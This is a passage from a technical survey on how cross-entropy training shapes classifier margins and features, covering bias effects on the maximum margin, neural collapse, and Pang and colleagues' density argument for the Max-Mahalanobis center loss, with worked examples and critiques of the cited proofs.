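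The proof uses the fact that, in the limit, w is a linear combination of support vectors whose coefficients sum to B. Every support vector has the coordinate Δ_k along r_k, so w has the coordinate BΔ_k there. This part of w adds the same amount to every score, as a bias would, so it doesn't help separate the classes. But it makes w longer, which reduces the margin, 1/‖w‖. The rest of w has a length of at least 1/γ, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the bound.

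### Two points that share a coordinate

If the first class has one feature vector at (11, 1) and the second class has one at (9, 1), the best boundary is the vertical line midway between them, with w = (1, 0), b = −10 and a margin of 1.

Let w = (p, q). The constraints 11p + q + b ≥ 1 and 9p + q + b ≤ −1 require p to be at least 1, and the minimum has p = 1 and q + b = −10. The SVM sets q = 0 and b = −10, because its objective does not include b. Gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises q² + b² as well, which gives q = b = −5. Then w = (1, −5), which has length √26, and the margin is about 0.196. The boundary still passes midway between the points, but it meets the line joining them at an angle of only 11°. The theorem's bound is exact here, since γ = 1, B = −5 and Δ = 1 also give 1/√26.

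Nar and colleagues remark that when the features occupy fewer dimensions, more terms Δ_k² enter the sum. The sum can then become much larger than 1/γ², so a poor margin becomes more likely. This would follow if B stayed the same, but B is part of the solution and changes with the offset. If both points have the second coordinate d, the limit has q = −10d/(1 + d²) and B = −10/(1 + d²):

| Shared coordinate d | q | B | Margin |
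|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.990 | −9.901 | 0.71 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 | 0.196 |
| 10 | −0.990 | −0.099 | 0.71 |
| 100 | −0.100 | −0.001 | 0.995 |

The remark is wrong as a general rule. The margin is smallest at d = 1, where the shared coordinate equals the constant 1 that stands for the bias. It recovers at larger d because the shared coordinate then acts as a bias that needs only a small weight to shift all scores by a large amount. The number of shared directions doesn't matter in itself, because we can always rotate the axes so that one of them carries the whole offset. If the offset has length D, shifting all scores by β adds only β²/(1 + D²) to the quantity that gradient descent minimises, and this term approaches zero as D grows.

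The margin is thin in this example because the boundary has to lie far from the origin in the direction that separates the classes. The margin is 1 when the points are at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), but moving them to (101, 1) and (99, 1) reduces it to 0.02. Nar and colleagues are correct in their more cautious observation that moving all the features together can change the margin substantially.

Small changes to training can remove most of the effect. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) shows that when weights and biases have different learning rates, gradient descent minimises the squared length of the weights plus ρ times the squared length of the biases. A higher learning rate for the biases makes ρ smaller. With ρ = 0.01, the margin for the points at (11, 1) and (9, 1) rises from 0.196 to 0.995. Exempting the bias from weight decay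 should also help, because the b² term then drops out of the minimisation problem in the limit of very weak decay.

### A dispute about what was known

In a second paper, *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nar and Sastry (2019) complain that Soudry and colleagues did not mention the difference between the two margins, and say that this led others to believe that cross-entropy yields the true maximum margin. But the journal version of *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, which appeared in November 2018 and which Nar and Sastry cite, writes out both problems and states that the one with b² is not the SVM. The two groups therefore agree on the mathematics, but how much the difference matters in real networks remains an open question.

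Nar and Sastry also strengthen the theorem by showing that only the support vectors have to share coordinates. Subtracting the mean from the data is therefore not a reliable fix, because the training set can have zero mean while its support vectors are off-centre. They plot a dataset of this kind on which a linear classifier has a very thin margin.

However, the weaker condition is easy to satisfy. Any s points lie in a flat subspace of at most s − 1 dimensions, so the theorem applies whenever there are fewer support vectors than feature dimensions. Whether the predicted loss is noticeable depends on the sizes of B and the offset, which have to be measured.

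### Low-rank features

The argument against cross-entropy in deep networks depends on evidence that penultimate-layer features occupy few dimensions. Nar and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a binary classifier whose penultimate layer is linear and starts with all weights at zero. Gradient descent keeps all of its feature vectors on a single line through the origin.

They also trained a four-layer convolutional network with 84 features and ReLU activations on a binary task from CIFAR-10, with ordinary random initialisation. The features had rank 2 when the network was trained using gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or with batch normalisation, the first 20 of the 84 principal components captured almost all the variance. Nar and Sastry later proved that, in deep linear networks with one output, weight decay reduces every weight matrix to rank 1 for any loss, so low rank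 is not specific to cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the same happens without weight decay if the weights converge in direction.

Low rank does not imply a shared offset. If all features lie on a line through the origin, their coordinates in every perpendicular direction are zero, so the sum in Theorem 1 is zero and the bound equals the hard margin. This is the extreme case that Nar and colleagues prove, and their theorem predicts no loss of margin there. ReLU features are never negative, so their average usually lies away from the origin, and real networks may well have an offset. But Nar and colleagues report neither the offset nor B for their trained network, and they infer the thin feature margin from the low rank rather than measuring it.

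### Differential training

Nar and colleagues propose a loss that removes the problem at its source. For one feature z_1 of the first class and one feature z_2 of the second, the best direction for w is z_1 − z_2. Each step of ordinary training adds a multiple of z_1 and subtracts a multiple of z_2, but the two multiples usually differ, so w acquires a component along whatever the two features share. Differential training applies the logistic loss to pairs of features from opposite classes:

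sum over i and j of log[1 + exp(−w · (z_i − z_j))]

where z_i runs over the first class and z_j over the second. The bias and all shared coordinates cancel in each difference. Nar and colleagues prove that with fixed features, gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction of the true SVM. The bias comes afterwards, from the midpoint between the closest scores of the two classes. In the two-point example, the difference is (2, 0) whatever the value of d, so the margin is always 1. The number of pairs grows with the square of the dataset, but in their image experiment a few per cent of the pairs were enough to match the test accuracy of ordinary training.

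In neural networks, this loss failed to produce a large input margin. Nar and colleagues explain that it does not limit how far the features move when the image changes, so they switched to a squared error, [w · (z_i − z_j) − 1]², which has a finite target for each pair. The new loss differs from cross-entropy in using both pairs and a squared error, so its success would not show that the shared offset was the cause.

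A four-layer convolutional network classified all of its training images, CIFAR-10 planes and horses, correctly under both ordinary and differential training. Its accuracy on clean test images was 93.65% with ordinary training and 94.65% with differential training. PGD found adversarial examples with small perturbations for the ordinary network, but it failed on most test images for the network with differential training. That network also kept much higher accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack.

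These are weak tests by current standards. Nar and colleagues took both attacks from the Foolbox library. They don't report the number of steps or mention restarts, and they describe no attack adapted to the new loss. Results from such tests can be misleading. For example, the label-smoothing network of Fu and colleagues resisted PGD but not a stronger attack. The planes-and-horses result is at best a loose upper bound on robust accuracy.

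The second paper also weakens the case against cross-entropy in particular. In a two-dimensional toy problem, cross-entropy gave a much smaller margin than squared error from all six random starting points. But when Nar and Sastry trained a four-layer network on images of planes and horses, neither loss gave a large margin on the test set. They proposed a new remedy, training with squared error while perturbing the inputs to every layer. Perturbing only the images increased the margin on the training set but not on the test set. Even the first paper's discussion includes the caveat that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy.

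### Many classes and learned features

Theorem 1 covers only two classes. Nar and Sastry justify this restriction by arguing that the simplest case should come first and that many important decisions, such as whether a patient has a disease, are binary. The algebra extends to more classes. In the many-class problem that Mor and Carmon describe, each output weight w_k has a component along the shared offset proportional to its bias b_k. If the offset is perpendicular to all differences between the classes, and the classes are otherwise symmetric around the origin, the biases are zero and the offset does not reduce the margin. Neural collapse produces symmetry around the mean of the features, but not necessarily around the origin.

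In the two-point example with d = 10, the bias is only −0.099, yet the margin is 29% below the best value. The small biases that Park and colleagues measured in ImageNet networks therefore don't establish whether those networks' margins are close to the best value. A direct test would compare the feature margin of a trained network with the hard margin of an SVM fitted to the same features.

The assumption of fixed features is the more serious restriction. Soudry and colleagues apply their theorem to the last layer of a network only if the features stop changing at some point and are separable by then. In ordinary training, the features h change along with the output weights, and biases in earlier layers can shift all the features together towards or away from the origin. Theorem 1 doesn't determine the direction of this shift.

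The margin that training favours also depends on the optimiser and the form of the network. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues on a simple dataset, Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction that gradient descent approaches after two million epochs. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an earlier proof that Adam favours the ordinary margin covered a version without momentum, whose stability constant was so dominant that it behaved much like gradient descent. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's bias depends on the learning-rate schedule. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2022) shows that if a network's output scales at different rates with different parameters, gradient descent tends towards the solution of a different margin problem.

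Later theory has mostly studied whole networks instead of the last layer, and it casts doubt on whether reaching the maximum margin would bring robustness. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic or exponential loss. It identifies settings in which every network that satisfies the KKT conditions of the margin problem is vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves the same for clustered data and shows that these vulnerable networks classify new clean examples well. Nar and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to training that falls short of the widest margin, but in these theorems the bias toward a wide margin, measured relative to the size of the parameters, leads to the vulnerable network.

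The outcome also depends on the architecture. Min and Vidal proved that shallow networks trained on clustered data do become robust if they use a polynomial version of ReLU instead of the ordinary one, as *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) recounts.

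## Neural collapse, the arrangement of classes late in training

Maximum-margin theory for the last layer describes how the output weights adapt to fixed features. In a deep network, training changes the features too. Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers long after the networks stopped making errors on the training images. In every combination of network and dataset they tested, the features and output weights moved towards the same simple arrangement. They called this process neural collapse.

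### An experiment with 480 networks

Papyan and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each of seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, STL10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. All the networks used softmax cross-entropy, weight decay and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of images. For each type of network, they tried 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, which made 480 networks in total. Their results on collapse describe 21 of these, the network with the lowest final test error for each combination of dataset and network type.

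Training lasted 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets. The terminal phase of training starts when the training error reaches zero, but some of the datasets contain wrong labels, so Papyan and colleagues counted it as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. Their setup favoured a clean pattern because every class had the same number of images and, without data augmentation, the networks saw the same images in every epoch.

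Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21 networks, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. It fell for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, ResNet on ImageNet, and DenseNet on ImageNet, the last by 2.7 points. Papyan and colleagues also attribute better adversarial robustness to the terminal phase.

### The four properties

Let μ_c be the average feature vector of class c over the training images, and μ_G the average over all classes. The within-class covariance Σ_W measures how far feature vectors scatter around their own class mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures how far the class means scatter around μ_G. M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means μ_c − μ_G. As training continues:

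| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Σ_W → 0 |
| Convergence to a simplex | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ − ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ → 0 and cos(μ_c − μ_G, μ_k − μ_G) → −1/(C − 1) for all c ≠ k |
| Self-duality | Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 |
| Nearest class centre | the class with the largest w_k · z + b_k → the class with the smallest ‖z − μ_k‖ |

Variability collapse means that all training images of a class end up with the same feature vector. Since the features can keep growing during training, Papyan and colleagues measured the scatter within classes (Σ_W) relative to the scatter between them (Σ_B), as trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where † is the pseudoinverse and C is the number of classes. Doubling every feature vector leaves this number unchanged. Self-duality means that each class's output weight vector points in the direction from the global feature mean to that class's mean.

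The third and fourth properties follow if the first two hold exactly. Papyan and colleagues prove this for the output weights that minimise squared error and for the maximum-margin weights that cross-entropy training approaches. The step from the third property to the fourth is short. If w_k is proportional to μ_k − μ_G and the bias compensates for the global mean, the network chooses the class with the largest (μ_k − μ_G) · (z − μ_G). The squared distance from z to μ_k is

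‖z − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_k − μ_G) · (z − μ_G) + ‖μ_k − μ_G‖²

The first and last terms of the squared distance are the same for every class, so the class with the largest inner product has the nearest mean. The maximum-margin proof uses features with the global mean already subtracted, so it leaves out the shared offset that, according to Nar and colleagues, can reduce the margin.

### The simplex

A simplex equiangular tight frame consists of C vectors of equal length whose pairwise cosine is −1/(C − 1). This is the lowest cosine that C vectors can all have with one another. If C unit vectors have pairwise cosine ρ, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)ρ. This can't be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(C − 1), and at that value the vectors sum to zero.

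For three classes, the simplex is an equilateral triangle around the origin, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Four classes form a regular tetrahedron. In general, C vectors need C − 1 dimensions. If the centred class means have length r, the distance between any two of them is r√(2C/(C − 1)). The decision boundary lies halfway, so this distance also determines the feature margin:

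| Classes | Cosine | Angle | Feature margin when r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 1 |
| 3 | −1/2 | 120° | 0.866 |
| 10 | −1/9 | 96.4° | 0.745 |
| 100 | −1/99 | 90.6° | 0.711 |
| 1,000 | −1/999 | 90.06° | 0.707 |

With many classes, the simplex is hard to distinguish from a set of unrelated directions. Two random directions in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space typically form an angle within one or two degrees of 90°. Angles near 90.06° are therefore weak evidence of collapse on ImageNet, and shrinking scatter within classes is stronger evidence.

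### A model in which the features are free

A network's many layers make its final state hard to derive. The 2020 paper *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* greatly simplified the problem by introducing the unconstrained features model, which drops every layer except the last and optimises each training image's feature vector directly. The justification is that a large network can map the training images to almost any set of feature vectors.

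Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study a version with weight decay. There are C classes with n images each, and the objective is to minimise

(average of L over all Cn images) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_Z/2)‖Z‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the output weights and ‖Z‖² is the same sum for the feature vectors. Real weight decay penalises the parameters of h instead of the features. Zhu and colleagues argue that the difference is small, because the sizes of the weights and the inputs together limit the size of the features.

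They prove that every minimum has the collapsed form if the number of feature dimensions, d, is at least C. To do this, they derive a lower bound on the objective and show which arrangements attain it. A short version of the argument follows.

In the model, the features within a class coincide at the optimum because they all minimize the same function. With W and b fixed, each feature vector z of class k adds to the objective its loss plus a multiple of its squared length. The loss is convex in z and the squared length is strictly convex, so this sum has a single minimizer, which all n feature vectors of the class must equal.

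The lengths balance because the loss depends only on products of weights and features. Multiplying W by t and dividing every feature vector by t leaves the logits unchanged, so the best t minimises the penalty. This happens when λ_W‖W‖² = λ_Z‖Z‖², and the two penalties add up to √(λ_W λ_Z) ‖W‖‖Z‖. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that weight decay on the output weights alone would let the loss approach zero without collapse, because the features could grow to compensate.

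The next step concerns the differences s_y − s_j between the correct logit and each wrong one. Let m be the average of these differences over all classes y and all wrong classes j. By convexity, the average loss is at least log[1 + (C − 1)e^−m], with equality only if all the differences are the same. The lowest loss for given lengths therefore requires the largest possible m. In the sum over all pairs of classes the biases cancel, which leaves

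m = [1/(C − 1)] × sum over k of (w_k − w̄) · z_k

where w̄ is the average output weight and z_k is the common feature vector of class k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖W‖‖Z‖/[(C − 1)√n]. Reaching that value requires w̄ = 0 and makes every z_k the same multiple of its w_k, which is self-duality. Since all the differences must also be equal, the output weights must have equal lengths and equal pairwise cosines, and the biases must be equal. Vectors with these properties that add up to zero form a simplex.

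Only the scale remains. Substituting the bound on m into the penalty reduces the objective to

log[1 + (C − 1)e^−m] + κm, with κ = (C − 1)√(n λ_W λ_Z)

This is the same form that label smoothing gives the loss when all margins are equal. At the minimum, the wrong classes have a total probability of κ. With ten classes and κ = 0.01, the logit margin is 6.8. If κ reaches 0.9, all weights and features are zero at the minimum, so the simplex disappears.

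Some limit on length is essential, but it doesn't have to be weight decay. In *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, Lu and Steinerberger (2020) fix the feature vectors at length 1 and also obtain the simplex as the minimum, provided C is at most d + 1. Zhou and colleagues' theorem gives the same solution for normalised losses such as CosFace.

Zhu and colleagues also show that if d is larger than C, every other stationary point is a strict saddle, meaning the objective curves downwards in at least one direction. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such points. Because the final arrangement is predictable, they could fix the output weights at a simplex from the beginning and reduce the feature dimension to the number of classes. In ResNet-18, this cut memory use by more than 20% with no loss of test accuracy.

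### What the model leaves out

The unconstrained features model includes labels but no images, so two nearly identical photographs with different labels get feature vectors as far apart as those of a cat and a truck. Its feature map is defined only on the training set, and *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* acknowledges that such a map cannot generalise to test data.

Real networks can behave similarly. When Zhu and colleagues trained sufficiently large networks on randomly labeled images, the features of each class still collapsed into compact, evenly separated clusters. Collapse on the training set therefore shows that h is flexible enough to fit the labels, but not that it gives similar images similar features, which the input margin depends on.

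*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) brings the input data back into the analysis. It studies a two-layer ReLU network that starts from very small weights and is trained on cross-entropy without weight decay, using gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It assumes simple data, in which two inputs have a positive inner product if they belong to the same class and a negative one otherwise. Early in training, the neurons turn towards particular classes and make the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, the bias towards a wide margin aligns the features within each class.

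The result differs from the model in two ways. First, the features of a class lie on one ray from the origin but at different distances, because each feature's length is proportional to the inner product of its input with a fixed direction for the class. They coincide only after being rescaled to equal length. Second, the class means are at right angles instead of at 96.4° (for ten classes), because ReLU features can't be negative. They can form a simplex only after the global mean is subtracted. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' remark that, after a ReLU, the bias compensates for a nonzero global mean.

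*CÆNL* describes mixed results for deeper models. In some versions of the model with several layers, lower-rank arrangements have a lower objective than the simplex. But for certain regularised residual networks and transformers, collapse holds approximately at the global minimum, and the approximation improves with depth.

### Whether training gets that far

A theorem about the minimum doesn't determine how long training takes to approach it. Without weight decay, the loss approaches its minimum only as the weights grow without bound. Earlier work showed that gradient flow then converges in direction to a stationary point of a margin problem, but didn't rule out a saddle point. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) proved convergence to neural collapse in the unconstrained features model, for a special family of starting points and a number of classes that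 is a power of two.

The analysis also shows that with eight or more classes, training from some starting points first moves away from the simplex by natural measures of distance. Progress slows exponentially as the logits grow, so an unfavourable start can leave training close to a saddle for arbitrarily long. The usual small random initialisation tends to keep training away from these regions, which probably explains why experiments rarely show such detours.

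The choice of optimiser also affects neural collapse. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in 3,888 runs, using six optimisers and many settings of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They tracked the average output weight w̄, which has to be zero at full collapse. The loss gradients cancel in this average, so under SGD only weight decay can shrink it. They prove that it does so exponentially fast.

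Adam divides each coordinate of the gradient by a measure of its recent size, so the changes to different output weights no longer cancel. It treats weight decay as part of the gradient, which is called coupled decay. AdamW, a widely used variant, shrinks the weights in a separate, decoupled step. For a simplified form of AdamW in the unconstrained features model, Zhao and colleagues prove that w̄ does not go to zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, because AdamW doesn't follow the gradient of their objective. For a ResNet on FashionMNIST after 200 epochs, the measures of collapse were as follows, with zero meaning full collapse:

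| Optimiser | Size of w̄ (C‖w̄‖²) | Scatter within classes | Distance of weights from simplex | Mismatch of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled decay | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SGD and Adam lead to collapse and AdamW does not, but the difference appears to be one of degree. Even with AdamW, the scatter within classes fell by 97% from its initial value. SGD with decoupled decay ended about as far from collapse as AdamW on most measures, although they prove that its w̄ eventually vanishes. One likely reason is that momentum of 0.9 amplifies coupled decay about tenfold but not decoupled decay, so decoupled decay is much weaker at the same nominal setting.

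*Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) later found the opposite ranking of optimizers on a harder dataset, CIFAR-100. The measures of collapse approached zero there with AdamW but not with SGD. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, all the measures approached zero with both optimizers. The two papers use different networks and settings. Their conclusions also depend heavily on the criterion for collapse, since a measure that levels off at a small value looks like collapse on a graph even if it never reaches zero.

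*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) reports a case in which cross-entropy alone did not produce neural collapse. A fully connected network trained on MNIST with Adam classified almost all training images correctly within 20 epochs. Over 600 epochs of cross-entropy, its ratio of within-class to between-class variance never fell below 0.076, and the average feature length was still between 11 and 25 at the end. In other runs, Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs. The ratio then fell below 0.01 at around epoch 300, when the average feature length was down to about 1.05.

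Rupa found that this length was nearly constant for a given network and dataset, whatever the depth, width or weight decay, as long as the networks reached the same level of collapse. It was 5.9 for a ResNet on MNIST and 1.5 for the same ResNet on CIFAR-10. To test whether reaching this length triggers collapse, Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 at the moment of the switch. The features returned to the same length, and the time of collapse hardly changed. The threshold is thus the length at which training settles, and it is specific to squared error with weight decay. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error has targets of 0 and 1 for the logits, so it favours a definite feature length. A simplified calculation by Rupa puts that length at 0.95 for ten classes.

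Too much weight decay also prevented collapse in these experiments. With weight decay of 0.0005, none of the three networks reached a ratio below about 0.03, whereas all nine networks with weaker decay fell below 0.01. On CIFAR-100, none of three optimiser settings produced a valid collapse.

Ordinary training runs often stop early as well. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 on two image datasets and BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. The scatter within classes fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. In ResNet-50, they measured 100,352 numbers per image, 49 times the 2,048 that its linear layer receives, so they apparently used the features before the network averages them over the positions in the image. This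 weakens the evidence, because features can vary from position to position even when their averages have collapsed.

Zhou and colleagues measured the angles between output weights on CIFAR-10, and Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation on ImageNet. In both cases, ordinary training also fell short of full collapse.

### Unequal classes and too many classes

The symmetry of the simplex depends on the classes being equal in size. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) studies the unconstrained features model with several large classes and several small ones. As the ratio between their sizes increases, the angles between the output weights of the small classes shrink until these weights merge into a single vector. The paper calls this minority collapse and proves that it occurs as the ratio goes to infinity. Because the model has no biases, two classes with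 the same output weight have the same logit for every feature vector, so the classifier can't tell them apart. This causes the most errors when classes that are rare in the training data are common in use.

A simplex of C class vectors also needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Zhu and colleagues assume that d is at least C, which is usually true of image classifiers such as ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If there are at least two more classes than dimensions, the angles cannot all be equal and obtuse. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) shows that from this point up to twice as many classes as dimensions, the best arrangements consist of C − d smaller simplices at right angles to one another. For example, ten classes in eight dimensions could form two simplices of five vectors each, with angles of 104.5° within a simplex and 90° between the two. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse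 via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) recounts a theorem that the class vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere as the number of classes grows without limit while d stays fixed.

Language models have far too many classes for their features to form a simplex. Their classes are the tokens, or pieces of words, that can come next, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 feature dimensions. Token frequencies are also extremely unequal. Because the same text can continue in several ways, the training error never reaches zero and the terminal phase never begins. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) mentions that Wu and Papyan have defined modified collapse properties for such models.

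### Test images

Collapse is mainly a property of the training set. Hill and colleagues cite earlier work by Hui and others that found no collapse on held-out data. Results from Papyan and colleagues lead to the same conclusion. Their final VGG networks classified only 63.9% of test images correctly on CIFAR-100 and 50.1% on ImageNet. If every test image had the feature vector of its class's training mean, the networks would have classified all of them correctly.

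Papyan and colleagues did measure the fourth property on test images. The network's choice increasingly matched the class with the nearest training mean, but this agreement includes errors and doesn't require the test features to be close to any mean. *CÆNL* also cites theoretical work by Hong and Ling in which shallow networks collapse on the training data and still generalise poorly, because the data contain too little signal about the class.

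This limits how much collapse could improve robustness. An attacker usually starts from a test image, whose feature vector may be much closer to a decision boundary than the collapsed training features are.

### Collapse under other losses

Losses other than softmax cross-entropy also produce collapse. The first study of the unconstrained features model used squared error, and Rangamani and Unal list several later studies that found collapse in networks trained with squared error or other losses. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* tests binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this loss produced collapse faster than softmax cross-entropy in the first 50 epochs, and to a greater degree.

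Rangamani and Unal's experiments extend the pattern to regression, in which a network predicts numbers instead of classes. They trained networks with squared error to imitate the controllers of simulated robots, estimate people's ages from photographs, and predict a car's speed and steering. In the last several layers, the features came to occupy only as many dimensions as the target has, and their covariance lined up with the target's, but only when the networks were trained with weight decay.

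Their comparison also explains where the simplex comes from. A classification target is a list of C numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the classes are equal in size, the covariance of these targets is proportional to I − (1/C)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. The inner products between the vectors of a simplex form the same matrix, up to scale, so the collapsed features reproduce the geometry of the labels.

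Networks trained with squared error can reach the same final arrangement of compact, evenly spaced classes, so any vulnerability or robustness this arrangement might cause is not specific to cross-entropy. Cross-entropy differs in how it approaches the arrangement. Its gradient fades, so training may stop while the features are still widely scattered. The criticism by Pang and colleagues is about this scatter.

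## The argument that the loss spreads features too thinly

The criticism by Pang and colleagues starts from a shortage of data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a classifier can need many more training examples to resist attacks than to classify clean inputs well. They suggested that datasets such as CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust training. Collecting more images is expensive, so Pang and colleagues looked for a way to get more out of the existing ones. Their argument has four steps:

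1. The softmax cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits, so it does not fix where a feature vector lies.
2. Features with a low loss therefore spread thinly over feature space.
3. Robust learning needs many examples, and a region packed with training features supplies them locally.
4. Softmax cross-entropy is therefore badly suited to robustness, and a loss that packs features densely should do better.

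In the lecture slides *Robust Machine Learning in the Adversarial Setting*, Pang presents dense features as an alternative to adding labelled or unlabelled images.

The claim about logit differences is true of the loss by itself, but the claim that the loss spreads features thinly depends on a definition of density and a theorem about the volume between contours of the loss.

### Density between two contours

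Pang and colleagues define the sample density near a feature vector z as

SD(z) = ΔN / Vol(ΔB)

where ΔB is a small region containing z and ΔN is the number of training features in it. For ΔB they take everything between two neighbouring contours of the loss, that is, all points whose loss for the label y lies between ℓ and ℓ + Δℓ, where ℓ is the loss at z. They reason that training moves features only to lower the loss, so the density should change mainly from one contour to the next and stay roughly constant along each contour. A region of this kind is thin, but it can extend very far from z.

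Its volume depends on the shape of the contours. To cover several losses at once, they write the logit of class k as

s_k = −q_k ‖z − c_k‖² + β_k

Here c_k is a centre for the class in feature space, β_k is a constant, and q_k sets how quickly the logit falls with distance from the centre. They call q_k a variance, but it acts as the inverse of one, because a larger q_k makes the class narrower. One loss of this form, called L-GM, comes from Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*. It treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud and learns the mean and variance of each cloud during training. Ordinary softmax fits the form too, because

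w_k · z + b_k = −‖z − w_k/2‖² + ‖w_k‖²/4 + b_k + ‖z‖²

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in softmax. This leaves c_k = w_k/2 and q_k = 1 for every class.

The derivation uses the same two-class approximation as for flat contours, with j as the wrong class that has the highest logit. On the contour with loss ℓ,

s_y − s_j = −log(e^ℓ − 1)

If q_y = q_j, the squared terms in z cancel, and the contour is a hyperplane. Otherwise, completing the square gives a sphere:

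‖z − M‖² = B + log(e^ℓ − 1)/(q_y − q_j)

M = (q_y c_y − q_j c_j)/(q_y − q_j)

B = q_y q_j ‖c_y − c_j‖²/(q_y − q_j)² + (β_y − β_j)/(q_y − q_j)

Neither M nor B depends on the loss, so all the contours for a given pair of classes have the same centre.

### Theorem 1

If q_y and q_j differ, the theorem states that the density near z is proportional to

N_yj p_yj(ℓ) / [B + log(e^ℓ − 1)/(q_y − q_j)]^((d−1)/2)

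N_yj is the number of training examples of class y whose strongest wrong class is j, p_yj(ℓ) is the share of these examples per unit of loss, and d is the number of feature dimensions. The bracketed term is the squared radius of the contour, so the denominator is the radius to the power d − 1, which is proportional to the surface area of a sphere in d dimensions.

Suppose q_y = 1, q_j = 2, the two centres are 2 units apart, and the constants β are equal. Then B = 8, and M lies on the line through the centres, 2 units beyond c_j.

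| Loss ℓ of a class y example | Radius of the contour |
|---|---|
| 0.693 (the decision boundary) | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 3.55 |
| 0.0001 | 4.15 |
| 0.000001 | 4.67 |

As the loss falls, the features of class y move to larger spheres. The radius grows slowly, but in high dimensions even slow growth lowers the density sharply. With 64 dimensions, lowering the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the density about 18,000-fold if the numerator stays the same.

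The spheres of class j, by contrast, shrink as the loss falls, until they reach the point M, where the loss is about 0.0003 and can't fall further. The features of class j therefore gather around that point. Pang and colleagues derive this lower bound and say that training tends to avoid this case because the loss can't reach zero. But whenever two classes have different values of q, one is narrower, and the narrowest class is in this position whichever class is its strongest rival. The only exception is if the values of q become equal, and then Theorem 1 no longer applies.

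The proof also contains a slip. It multiplies the surface area of the sphere by Δℓ, the difference in loss between the two contours, when the volume depends on the difference in radius. Converting one into the other gives a density proportional to

N_yj p_yj(ℓ) (1 − e^−ℓ) / [B + log(e^ℓ − 1)/(q_y − q_j)]^((d−2)/2)

The correction strengthens the argument. If every loss falls a hundredfold, the same examples occupy a range of losses a hundred times narrower, so p_yj rises about a hundredfold. In the 64-dimensional example, density then drops only 180-fold under the printed formula, but about 16,000-fold under the corrected one.

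### The Max-Mahalanobis center loss

Pang and colleagues propose to drop softmax from training and pull each feature vector towards a fixed point. Their Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss is

L_MMC = ½ ‖z − c_y‖²

where the centres c_1 to c_C all have the same preset length, 10 in their main experiments, and never change during training. At test time, softmax can still convert the distances to the centres into probabilities, and the nearest centre determines the predicted class.

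Fixing the centres solves a problem with the older center loss, which has the same formula but moves each centre to follow the features of its class. Training with the center loss alone can reduce it to zero by shrinking all features and centres to the origin, so it has to be combined with softmax cross-entropy.

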